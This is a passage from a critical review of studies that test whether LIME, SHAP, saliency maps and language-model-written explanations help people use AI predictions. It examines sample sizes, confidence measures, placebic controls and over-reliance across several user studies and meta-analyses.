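Abarca and colleagues conclude that the software is usable. But they report success rates as if all 20 participants had done every task, while their appendix assigns the three single-method tasks to one half of the participants and the comparison to the other. If the appendix is right, 80% means eight people out of ten, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Participants succeeded if they displayed the explanation and interpreted it aloud. The stated criterion does not require the interpretation to be correct, and Kaur and colleagues' results suggest that it often might not be. The study also did not measure task times, so it covers effectiveness but not efficiency.

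On the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, the median answer was 5 out of 5 for usefulness and accuracy and 4 for everything else. The high rating for accuracy is odd, because participants were agreeing that the explanations showed how accurate the model was, and none of the three methods shows how often a model is right. Participants may have been thinking of the model's test results, which they had opened earlier, or misunderstood the charts.

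Novices gave higher ratings than experts, who wanted more detailed and complete explanations. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.082). Abarca and colleagues compared the groups only by whether each person's average rating was above or below the median, which discards information and makes a real difference harder to detect.

Abarca and colleagues also report how consistent the answers were, using Cronbach's alpha. Alpha approaches 1 when people who agree strongly with one statement on a questionnaire also agree strongly with the others, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. It was 0.74 for satisfaction but only 0.60 for a trust questionnaire. The ten trust statements ranged from confidence in the model to experience with similar systems, so there was little reason to expect consistent answers. They write that explanations improved people's confidence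 and their sense that the system was predictable, but every participant received explanations, so the study had no comparison group. Participants also completed the System Usability Scale, but the paper gives no score.

### LIME and SHAP as charts to read

In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could correctly read the charts that LIME and SHAP produce. They recruited people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had never used methods like LIME, and analysed the answers of 46. Each person saw explanations from one of the two methods for a neural network that sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices. In a trial run, participants had relied on what they knew about things like crime rates instead of reading the charts, so the researchers renamed the five features F1 to F5.

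Jalali and colleagues measured comprehensibility and predictability. Comprehensibility was how well people could apply what they learned about features from the charts to another home in the same price class. Predictability, which is close to simulatability, was how well the explanations helped people predict the model's output for a new home, whether or not that output was correct. People earned 2 points for a correct answer, lost 1 for a wrong one, and got 0 for "I do not know".

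| Measure | LIME (24 people) | SHAP (22 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility, home the model was confident about | 5.42 | 8.18 |
| Comprehensibility, home near the decision boundary | 6.00 | 5.55 |
| Predictability | 6.38 | 5.64 |
| Correct predictions of the model's output | 20 of 48 | 15 of 44 |
| Correct predictions after more examples | 31 of 48 | 23 of 44 |

Across both homes, SHAP scored higher on comprehensibility (13.73 against 11.42), but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.12). The paper calls the methods equally comprehensible, but the test was too small to support that conclusion. SHAP users did significantly worse on the home near the decision boundary, where a small change would alter the predicted class. If this is a general pattern, SHAP charts are hardest to read when a prediction is least certain. But the study compared only one home of each kind, so something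 else about the second home could have caused the drop.

Participants were poor judges of their own performance. Of 20 who said which home had been harder, 15 chose the first, and one explained that by the second it was clear how to use the charts. Yet none of the 15 answered the questions about the second home correctly. Among LIME users, confidence was unrelated to scores. A satisfaction questionnaire would have recorded participants' growing comfort with the charts but not their mistakes.

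LIME users predicted the model's output correctly 42% of the time and SHAP users 34%. Guessing among the three price classes would be right about a third of the time. The task was hard because the model misclassified both test homes, so people who worked out the correct price class would give the wrong answer. Participants then saw explanations of more homes, including some that the model had misclassified, and their success rate rose to 65% with LIME and 52% with SHAP. Jalali and colleagues attribute this to the extra examples. But participants were answering the same questions about the same two homes a second time, and no group did so without the extra examples, so practice may account for some of the gain.

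The participants' complaints suggest simpler improvements. SHAP's charts changed scale from one home to the next, so a long bar could represent a tiny contribution, which some people misread as large. Using the same scale for every home would make the charts easier to read without changing the attributions. LIME's charts gave ranges for each feature that varied between homes of the same class, with no explanation.

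### Which users and which tasks?

Since usability depends on the user and the task, each of these results applies to a fairly narrow situation.

| Study | Users | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 22 practitioners, mostly data scientists | Describing their own work in interviews |
| Kaur and colleagues | Data scientists | Finding common problems with SHAP or a readable model |
| Abarca and colleagues | 10 novices and 10 experts in machine learning | Producing explanations and interpreting them aloud |
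| Jalali and colleagues | 46 people with machine-learning experience | Reading charts and predicting a model's output, with unnamed features |

None of the four studies tested doctors or loan officers making decisions about real people. Experience with models didn't prevent misreading in Kaur and colleagues' study, so there is little reason to assume that people without that experience would do better. But they might notice things a data scientist would miss, such as a spoiled blood sample. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors can use an attribution chart in thirty seconds would have to test them on that task, with the same time limit.

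## Can an explanation raise confidence without being useful?

Suppose a reviewer must judge 100 components as either sound or defective, with advice from a model that is right about 80 of them. Rejecting the model's answer means giving the other one. Without explanations, the reviewer accepts 68 of the model's right answers and 8 of its wrong ones. With explanations, the reviewer accepts 76 right answers and 16 wrong ones.

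| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 | 8 | 76 | 68 + 12 = 80 |
| With explanations | 76 | 16 | 92 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

With the explanations, the reviewer accepts 16 more answers, eight right and eight wrong, and so is still correct 80% of the time. If all mistakes are equally serious, the explanations have a behavioural value of zero. If accepting a wrong answer does twice as much harm as overruling a right one, the total harm rises from 28 units to 36. A researcher who recorded only how often the reviewer agreed with the model, or how confident the reviewer felt, could mistake this for a success.

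In general, if a model is right in a share *p* of cases, the change in accuracy on a two-option task is

$$\Delta A = p\,\Delta_R-(1-p)\,\Delta_W,$$

where Δ<sub>R</sub> is the change in the share of right answers that people accept, and Δ<sub>W</sub> is the same for wrong answers. In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 0. Now suppose that explanations make the reviewer accept 10 percentage points more of the model's answers, whether they are right or wrong. Accuracy would rise by 6 points, although the reviewer would be no better at telling good advice from bad. With a model that is right only half the time, the same explanations would change nothing.

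### When people are as accurate as the model

People can therefore benefit from explanations that merely persuade them, if the model is better at the task than they are. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier experiments on explanations, and in all eight, people with the model's help did no better than the model alone. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy unaided and 74.6% with help. The model alone achieved 87.0%, so people could have improved just by agreeing with it more often.

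To remove this advantage, Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Some participants judged 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews, where the model was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, where the model was right 65% of the time. The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers and had about 100 in each group after screening. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations were usually words highlighted by LIME. No automatic method produced reasonable explanations for the LSAT, so one of the researchers wrote short arguments based on a test-preparation book.

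On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the model's answer and confidence, which was also more accurate than the model alone. With LIME highlights added, they were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and the LSAT, highlighting or arguing for the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the example of the 100 components.

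Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong, people were about 5% more accurate with explanations than without. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could easily spot the model's mistakes on these reviews. Participants found out after each review whether they had been right, so they may have learned to discount the model's advice.

To discourage people from accepting doubtful answers, the researchers also showed arguments for both of the leading answers, instead of only one, when the model's confidence was below a threshold. People then agreed with the model less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. One possible reason is that the model was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in each set on which it was least confident, so people who became generally more sceptical about these reviews would have rejected more right answers than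 wrong ones. But these reviews also included seven of the model's eight mistakes, so people could already tell from its confidence where to be careful, and an explanation had to improve on that.

Participants nevertheless appreciated some of the explanations. Among people judging beer reviews, 70% of those who saw arguments chosen by a person and adapted to the model's confidence said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for books, and 63% and 45% for the LSAT. These explanations would have done better in a survey, even though the researchers detected no improvement in people's decisions.

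### Five tasks with language models as judges

Many developers now use a language model to turn feature attributions into prose. In an earlier study, Lukassen and colleagues found that such texts scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) then tested whether these texts help with a task, using two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, instead of human readers.

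The predictions came from a model that forecast a French household's weekly electricity consumption. Its inputs were the consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. For each of 60 test weeks, the software calculated SHAP values, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote an explanation of up to 200 words. The same two language models then acted as judges, making 2,730 judgements in five experiments:

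1. **Size of the error.** The judge estimated whether the forecast was wrong by less than 5%, 5–15%, 15–30% or at least 30%.
2. **Placebic control.** The task was the same, but some judges received a text about a different week.
3. **Altered inputs.** The researchers changed the three most influential inputs, and the judge predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same.
4. **Learning from examples.** The judge saw five earlier weeks with the size of each error, then estimated the error for a new week without a text.
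5. **Distorted inputs.** The judge decided whether a forecast was reliable. In half of the cases, the researchers had made earlier winter consumption implausibly low or summer consumption implausibly high.

Every judge saw the inputs and the forecast. In the table, "performance figures" measure the model's average accuracy, and confidence is the judge's own rating from 1 to 5.

| Experiment | Additional information | Correct | Confidence |
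|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the error | None | 35.8% | 3.33 |
| | SHAP values | 38.3% | 3.41 |
| | Performance figures | 39.2% | 3.50 |
| | SHAP values and performance figures | 41.7% | 3.81 |
| | SHAP values, performance figures and text | 39.2% | 3.92 |
| Placebic control | SHAP values and performance figures | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| | The same, with the text for that week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| | The same, with a text for another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |
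| Altered inputs | No text | 53.3% | 3.97 |
| | Text | 57.9% | 4.00 |
| Learning from examples | Examples without texts | 36.4% | 3.57 |
| | Examples with texts | 40.5% | 3.57 |
| Distorted inputs: normal cases | No text | 95.0% | 3.98 |
| | Text | 98.3% | 3.99 |
| Distorted inputs: distorted cases | No text | 30.0% | 3.82 |
| | Text | 15.0% | 3.89 |

In the first four experiments, the texts made no significant difference to accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that high-quality explanations can fail to be useful. However, accuracy was slightly higher with the correct text in three of the four experiments, and the results are too uncertain to rule out moderate benefits.

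The first two experiments were also a poor test. The forecast error was between 5% and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge who always chose that range would have been right 48.3% of the time. The judges did worse than this in every condition. They may have been bad at the task, or the task may have been nearly impossible with the information they had, since SHAP values describe how the model reached a forecast, not how far the forecast is from the truth. The paper calls the first task forward simulatability, but the judges had already seen the output that people are supposed to predict in such a test.

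The judges' answers also seem to have depended on how the researchers presented the task. Judges given SHAP values, performance figures and the correct text were right 39.2% of the time in the first experiment and 47.9% in the second, although the information and the question were the same. This gap is larger than any effect of the texts in the first four experiments.

### Did the texts raise confidence?

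Lukassen and colleagues claim that the presence of the texts, not their content, inflated confidence, but the evidence is weaker than their abstract suggests. In the first experiment, SHAP values and performance figures raised the judges' confidence more than the text did. They raised it from 3.33 to 3.81, with no significant gain in accuracy. Adding the text raised it only to 3.92, which was not a significant further increase (*p* = 0.62). Confidence did not rise significantly in the third or fourth experiments, and it did not clearly change in the fifth.

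The claim that an explanation can raise confidence without being useful depends mainly on the placebic control. A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but no relevant content. The term goes back to a 1978 paper by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz about uninformative justifications people give each other. Researchers use placebic explanations to test whether people respond to an explanation's content or only to receiving one. If a placebic explanation raises confidence as much as a real one, the content probably isn't responsible for the increase.

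The correct text raised the judges' confidence from 3.81 to 3.95 (*p* = 0.002), and the text about another week raised it to 3.90, just short of significance (*p* = 0.051). The difference between the two texts wasn't significant either (*p* = 0.12). This is consistent with confidence rising simply because a text was present, but it doesn't establish that the two texts had equal effects. The control was also imperfect, because a text about another week can still be accurate about the model in general.

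### Distorted inputs and false reassurance

The fifth experiment had the clearest effect. The judges identified 30% of the forecasts from distorted inputs as unreliable without texts, but only 15% with them. Their accuracy on normal cases rose slightly, from 95.0% to 98.3%, because they called more forecasts reliable whether or not they were. Average accuracy over equal numbers of normal and distorted cases fell from 62.5% to 56.7%.

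The texts could still be faithful, because the researchers recalculated the SHAP values from the distorted inputs and the texts described those values accurately. If the distorted inputs showed very low consumption for several winter weeks, a text could correctly explain that this had lowered the forecast, without mentioning that such low consumption was implausible. A faithful explanation can therefore make a forecast look reasonable when its inputs are wrong. Lukassen and colleagues recommend displaying a separate warning about unusual inputs, preferably before the explanation.

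The researchers counted every forecast from undistorted inputs as "reliable", even though some were wrong by more than 30%. The experiment therefore measured whether the judges noticed distorted inputs rather than bad forecasts.

Using language models as judges limits all these results. The 2,730 judgements came from only two models, so they aren't equivalent to a sample of 2,730 readers. A language model loses nothing if it is confident and wrong, so its confidence ratings don't measure trust. The judges also had no trouble understanding a list of SHAP values, which many people find hard and a written explanation should make easier. Lukassen and colleagues think people might be more easily swayed by fluent text, but people might also gain more from it, and this experiment can't show which effect would be larger. Both judges date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer language models might notice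 the distorted inputs more often.

### Faulty explanations shown to people

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, used people, and tested both misleading and irrelevant explanations. On a recruitment site, 1,058 participants guessed people's ages from photographs. Most groups also saw a prediction from the same fairly accurate model, and some saw one of three saliency maps with it:

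- a map from the model that made the prediction, which usually highlighted areas around the eyes and lines on the face
- a map from a second model, which the researchers had trained on altered photographs so that it learned to use the background
- a random map that highlighted an area near the edge of the photograph

| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
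| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and the correct map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and the second model's map | 8.5 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 |
| Prediction from an AI introduced as "Pat" | 8.0 |

The prediction helped, but none of the maps significantly changed accuracy. Giving the model a name and a picture worked as well as the correct map. Participants also rated how reasonable and easy to understand the explanations were. They gave the correct maps an average of 5.37 out of 7 and the random maps 4.71, although the random maps didn't highlight the face.

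Chu and colleagues conclude that faulty explanations did not significantly reduce trust. They measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's prediction, which this report calls reliance. The maps could still have had a substantial effect. The intervals are consistent with correct maps bringing guesses up to 1.08 years closer to the prediction than showing the prediction alone did, or with random maps pushing them up to 1.48 years further away. Either change would be 30–40% of the average distance between guess and prediction.

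Ignoring a faulty map was also sensible, because the prediction beside it still came from the better model. One participant noticed that the model did badly at finding faces, but wrote that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Anyone who stopped using the predictions because of a random map would probably have guessed worse. The experiment still raises doubts about using saliency maps as a warning, since faulty maps did not significantly reduce reliance even on photographs where the prediction was inaccurate.

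People may also be satisfied with explanations that don't help them. Lukassen and colleagues cite experiments by Shymanski and colleagues in which users found placebic explanations as satisfying as explanations they could act on.

### Six radiologists and a model that was often wrong

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) asked six radiologists to judge how likely 36 lung nodules were to be malignant. For 12 nodules, the radiologists saw only the model's prediction. For another 12, they also saw its scores for features such as roundness and sharpness, and for the last 12, they saw example images of each feature as well. The model was designed to base its prediction on these features, so the explanations weren't post hoc, but the study can still indicate how doctors react to reasons for a wrong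 answer.

The researchers chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. When the model was right, the radiologists' judgements became more accurate as they received more explanation. When it was wrong, they were least accurate when shown scores and example images together. Their confidence in correct predictions stayed about the same in all three conditions, but their confidence in wrong ones tended to rise with more explanation.

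With only six radiologists, this is a tendency, not a firm result. Each condition used different nodules, which could explain some of the differences. The radiologists also worked from a single flat image, without the three-dimensional scans and patient histories they would normally use. Gallée and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the radiologists less confident and more willing to follow the model. Even so, five of the six said that the feature scores helped them determine malignancy. The radiologists could accurately report that the scores resembled their own criteria without knowing whether the scores had improved their decisions.

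### Better understanding, or a better impression?

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether written explanations make charts such as those from LIME and SHAP easier to understand. Their 128 online participants saw each of seven charts, on topics from credit risk to faulty circuit boards, once alone and once with an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Half saw the charts with explanations first.

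Agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 without texts to 3.96 with them, on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement with a statement about trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Ratings rose in all seven situations, and they rose most among people with the least experience of explainable AI. This is good evidence that the texts improved people's impression of the charts and the predictions.

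Each main result came from a single question about how participants felt, so the study does not show whether the texts improved their understanding or decisions. It did not measure whether they could predict the model's output or would reject a wrong prediction. Truss and colleagues calculate that the texts raised perceived trust almost entirely by raising perceived understanding. But participants rated both after viewing the same page, so one general impression could have raised both.

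The texts also did more than explain the charts. The researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol to support the idea of people and AI working together and to include relevant improvements in accuracy. In the text about circuit boards, for example, participants read that the heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A reader could reasonably trust the prediction more because of that figure, without understanding the heatmap any better. Comparing these texts with equally long ones that reported the same test results without explaining the charts would help to separate these effects.

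### Average effects on trust and on decisions

In a meta-analysis titled *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust. If the relationship is linear, explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. They describe the correlation as moderate in the abstract but, more accurately, as weak in the results section.

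The average is hard to interpret because the studies differed so much. They covered subjects from user interfaces to data governance, and chance alone would not explain most of the variation in their results. Sixty measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. Atf and Lewis describe the other 30 as using qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and it is unclear how these produced correlations that could be averaged with the rest. A correlation with trust, whatever its size, also doesn't show whether the models people trusted deserved it.

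Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined performance instead. They analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, with many experiments supplying several. An effect size here is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which lets researchers compare tasks with different scoring systems.

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people with AI help performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone, person or AI. Experiments that provided explanations did not differ significantly from the others on either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

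Vaccaro and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish that explanations make no difference. They compared experiments that included explanations with experiments that didn't, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and models. The effects of good and bad explanations could also have cancelled out in the average. They suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

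In newer experiments, by contrast, the gain from AI help over people working alone was larger when the AI provided an explanation (*p* = 0.002). This finding comes from *AutoAnalysis*, in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) automated their earlier analysis, using AI agents to find papers and extract the data. The automated version covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI help again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35.

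This weakens the case for dismissing explanations in general, but it doesn't show that they helped people recognise wrong answers. The gain over people working alone was larger when the AI was better at the task than they were. In such cases, explanations can raise accuracy just by making people agree with the AI more often, as the formula for the 100 components implies. The researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory and warn that it can't establish causes. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so mistakes by the AI agents could have affected the results.

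### When an explanation makes a mistake easy to find

Some experiments have found that explanations reduce over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people accept wrong answers partly because checking them takes too much effort. People weigh that effort against what they would gain from catching a mistake.

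Suppose a model is wrong one time in five, and someone would spend ten minutes to avoid a wrong answer. Checking each answer is then worth up to two minutes. If they can solve the problem themselves in thirty seconds, they will check the answer with or without an explanation. If solving it takes five minutes, they will accept the answer unchecked. But if an explanation lets them check it in one minute, checking becomes worthwhile.

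Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. In the first study, half the participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggested exit was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could discover the mistake without solving the maze.

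For small and medium mazes, the highlighted path didn't change how often people accepted wrong exits. For large mazes, it reduced over-reliance and, according to a further analysis, made people more accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction for medium mazes, so they underestimated how hard a task must be for an explanation to reduce over-reliance. The other studies supported their theory. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, for example when it was a highlighted path instead of a list of directions ("left, up, right"). It also fell when participants could earn more for correct answers.

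This is strong evidence that explanations can help in principle, because the researchers varied the difficulty of the task and the explanation separately. It is weaker evidence that LIME or SHAP helps, because the researchers created the paths themselves and made sure every wrong answer came with a visible error. Feature attributions have no visible error comparable to a path that goes through a wall. If a model mistakes a negative beer review for a positive one, LIME will highlight the words that made the model predict "positive", just as it would for a review that really was positive.

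*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer. It also argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the method, which would account for the many disappointing results.

The figures that Truss and colleagues showed their participants came from a circuit-board inspection experiment in which heatmaps also raised the share of defects that inspectors found, from 82.0% to 93.0%, without slowing them down. An inspector can look at the highlighted part of the board and see whether a component is missing. A saliency map on a photograph of a face doesn't allow the same kind of check, because looking at the highlighted wrinkles doesn't reveal the person's age.

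Nobody can verify a forecast when making the decision. A loan officer can't check whether an applicant will repay, and a doctor can't check whether a patient will deteriorate overnight. They can only check parts of the reasoning. For example, a doctor might notice that the forecast relied on a spoiled blood sample, but still wouldn't know what will happen to the patient.

It may therefore be too strong to say that explanations help only by letting people verify an answer. An explanation could also show that a model performs badly on a certain group of applicants, which would justify caution without verifying any particular answer. Fok and Weld do distinguish between judging reliance by the outcome and judging it by the person's strategy. Judging by strategy avoids counting every default on a sensible loan as over-reliance.

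### What separates helpful explanations from persuasive ones

In the maze and circuit board experiments, an explanation of a wrong answer could look different from an explanation of a right one, and checking it took less work than solving the problem unaided. The less successful experiments mostly lacked these two features. LIME highlights on beer reviews lacked the first, since they supported the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. The arguments for LSAT answers probably lacked both. The researchers could write a plausible argument for a wrong option, and a participant who wanted to test it still had to reason through the question. Only Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort of checking within their own experiments, so applying this account to the other experiments is an interpretation of their results.

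People also need a reason to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that made participants think harder before they could use the AI's advice. This reduced over-reliance, but participants also accepted fewer right answers. They performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so choosing a design by its trust ratings would have led to worse decisions.

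The comparison group also matters, because almost any help from an accurate model will look useful when compared with people working alone. When Bansal and colleagues compared explanations with showing only the model's answer and confidence, the explanations' advantage disappeared. An experiment also has to include enough wrong answers from the model, and report results on them separately, to show whether people became better at recognising them.

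An explanation that exposes mistakes could reduce agreement with the model. Suppose explanations help the reviewer of the 100 components spot and reject four of the eight wrong answers they used to accept, and the reviewer still accepts the same 68 right ones. The reviewer now accepts 72 answers instead of 76, but their accuracy rises from 80% to 84%.

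## How have post hoc methods fared on these criteria in practice?

People who build AI systems want explanations of trained models, but it is less clear how often they use the tools that already produce them. For *Trustworthy AI in practice*, Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024) surveyed 23 practitioners in writing and interviewed 11 others. When asked about hypothetical tools for preventing problems such as unfairness or a lack of transparency, the practitioners gave the highest rating to one that generates an explanation of a model after its creation. Baldassarre and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP already exist for this purpose.

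They conclude in their discussion that practitioners seldom use post hoc methods, perhaps because the existing tools don't suit their problems or because practitioners don't know about them. But their summary of findings cites the same chart and lists post hoc explanation among the most used strategies. The evidence that practitioners want explanations is therefore stronger than the evidence that they neglect existing tools. Some may already use LIME or SHAP and want something better, which would fit the difficulties that Kaur and colleagues observed among data scientists. It is also easy for practitioners to rate a hypothetical tool highly, since they haven't had to use it.

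Even when a chart reveals a fault, the team may not fix it. Half of the practitioners said their team had found a trustworthiness problem and not fixed it. Of the twelve who answered a question about why, seven said a solution would have taken too long, and six said it would probably have made the system perform worse. None said that nobody knew what to do.

These answers come from a small group with an average of two years' experience in AI, recruited through the researchers' own contacts. Most said that no more than 30% of their AI projects had reached production, so much of what they described was probably experimental work.

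### Software engineering: ten researchers rate LIME and SHAP

Technical debt refers to shortcuts that save time now but make software harder to change later. Architecture technical debt affects the structure of a whole system, for example when two parts of a program depend on each other, so that nobody can change one without changing the other. Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2026), in *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning*, trained a classifier to find Jira reports in which developers admit to this kind of debt. Teams use Jira to record faults and planned changes.

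The best version of the classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.72. F1 combines the share of flagged reports that describe such debt with the share of all such reports that the classifier finds. The classifier therefore made enough mistakes that its users needed to decide when to trust it.

Sutoyo and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to explain a model's predictions. For one report from the Apache Camel project, LIME produced a bar chart of influential words, including "dependency", "decoupled" and "refactor". SHAP highlighted words and phrases in the report, such as "simplify the code", and showed how they raised the model's predicted probability from a base value of 0.21 to 0.93.

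The team invited 17 researchers with at least five years' experience in technical debt or software architecture to judge the explanations, and ten did so. These ten rated both methods from 1 to 5 on eight goals taken from earlier lists.

| Goal | Definition, shortened | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | The model will act as intended | 3.40 | 3.10 |
| Informativeness | The model gives enough information to support a decision | 3.30 | 3.50 |
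| Interactivity | Users can adjust or query the model | 3.50 | 3.30 |
| Fairness | The model's decisions are unbiased | 3.80 | 3.20 |
| Confidence | The model reports how certain its predictions are | 3.70 | 3.50 |
| Accessibility | Users, including non-technical ones, can understand and use the model | 4.00 | 2.40 |
| Causality | The explanation suggests possible causes that someone can test | 4.10 | 3.10 |
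| Transferability | People can apply the model in other contexts | 3.50 | 3.10 |

LIME scored higher than SHAP on everything except informativeness. But with only ten raters, small differences between averages mean little. The 0.30 gap in trustworthiness is a total of three points across all ten, so a single expert who gave LIME 5 and SHAP 2 could have produced it.

Sutoyo and colleagues give only the averages, with no measure of how much the ratings varied. Suppose the differences between each expert's two ratings had a standard deviation *s* of one point. With *n* = 10 experts, the 95% interval around the average difference would extend

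$$2.26\times\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}=2.26\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 0.72$$

points either way. For trustworthiness, the interval would run from −0.42 to 1.02, and the intervals for informativeness and confidence would include zero as well. Only the gaps for accessibility (1.60) and causality (1.00) would exceed the margin. The accessibility gap would do so even if *s* were two points.

The experts' overall preference is just as fragile. Five preferred LIME, four preferred SHAP and one found them equally effective. The paper calls this a clear preference for LIME, but if one expert had switched from LIME to SHAP, more experts would have preferred SHAP.

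Another problem is that the list defines trustworthiness, fairness and transferability as properties of the model. LIME and SHAP explained the same model, so it can't have been fairer with LIME than with SHAP. One method might have provided better evidence of fairness, but it is hard to see how a list of words like "refactor" could do that. How easy the charts were to read may have influenced all the ratings.

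"Confidence" here refers to the model's reported certainty, not how sure the experts felt. LIME's higher score (3.70, against 3.50 for SHAP) is therefore puzzling, because the paper's example of a SHAP chart includes the model's probability, while its description of the LIME chart mentions only words and weights. Some experts may have rated how confident the charts made them.

Accessibility is the goal closest to usability, but the experts had to guess how accessible the explanations would be to other people. One called the SHAP plot "much more confusing to someone who may not have expertise in machine learning". The same expert thought SHAP's highlighted text gave better insight into the model's decisions than LIME's, so one person can find SHAP more informative but expect it to be less usable. Only a test with non-specialists could show whether they find it more confusing.

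Sutoyo and colleagues conclude that both methods significantly improved practitioners' understanding and trust, but their study can't show this. The raters were researchers, and nobody rated the predictions without explanations, so there is no baseline for measuring improvement.

Both the experts and the researchers noticed that the explanations sometimes highlighted irrelevant words. Sutoyo and colleagues give "from", "class" and "camel" as examples. They see this as a limitation of the explanation methods and, like several of the experts, suggest filtering such words out. But Camel is the name of a project, and the classifier may have learned to associate that project with technical debt, much as the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting". If so, the explanation was faithful, and filtering out "camel" would make it more plausible by hiding a fault in the model.

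LIME also did well in an earlier study that Sutoyo and colleagues cite. In a 2021 paper, Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and Grundy examined software developers' views of defect prediction, in which a model estimates which parts of a program are likely to contain faults. The developers most preferred LIME for understanding what had contributed to a prediction.

However, Schulte, Ledel and Herbold found an advantage for SHAP on a closely related task, explaining a model that decides whether a report describes a bug. They found that both LIME and SHAP could give reasonable explanations, but that SHAP's could be less ambiguous because it can pick out parts of sentences instead of isolated words. None of these preferences shows that the explanations helped developers find more faults or classify reports more accurately.

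### Car insurance: two accounts of one price

Delcaillau, Ly and colleagues (2022), in *Model Transparency and Interpretability*, apply a published list of five criteria to insurance. The criteria are the same as Lipton's and include trust and informativeness. They don't score any method on these criteria, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to take all five into account objectively. Instead, they consider which methods would suit a policyholder who wants to understand a price and an actuary who wants to check the model. They didn't test the methods on either group, so the conclusions are their own judgements.

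One study used records of more than 600,000 French motor policies to compare two models that predict how many claims a policyholder will make in a year. The first was a generalised linear model, the traditional choice for insurers, in which an actuary can read the effect of each feature from its coefficient. The second was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read. XGBoost's error on new data was about 3% lower.

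Before explaining XGBoost, Delcaillau and colleagues sensibly checked the post hoc methods for faithfulness on the linear model, since they already knew how it made its predictions. The methods that describe a model as a whole agreed well with its coefficients. For one policyholder, LIME and SHAP produced similar but not identical contributions, which Delcaillau and colleagues take as a reminder that neither represents the ground truth.

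Two explanations can differ even when neither is wrong. In a linear model of this kind, the effects of features multiply. If an older driver with an older car makes 0.05 claims a year on average, and being young and having a new car each double that number, then either feature alone raises it to 0.10 and both together raise it to 0.20. Measured in claims, being young adds 0.05 if the car is old and 0.10 if it is new. With the older driver and older car as the baseline, SHAP would average these two amounts and attribute 0.075 to youth. On a logarithmic scale, youth would make the same contribution whatever the car. The policyholder would need to know which scale the chart used to interpret it correctly.

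In one example, LIME and SHAP gave different explanations of an XGBoost model's prediction for a 19-year-old with a new car and a bonus-malus score of 125, which means a surcharge for past claims. The model predicted 0.94 claims a year, more than it predicted for 99% of policyholders. According to LIME, the bonus-malus score contributed most, with smaller contributions from the age of the car and the region. According to SHAP, the age of the car contributed most, and the type of fuel, the brand and the bonus-malus score also mattered.

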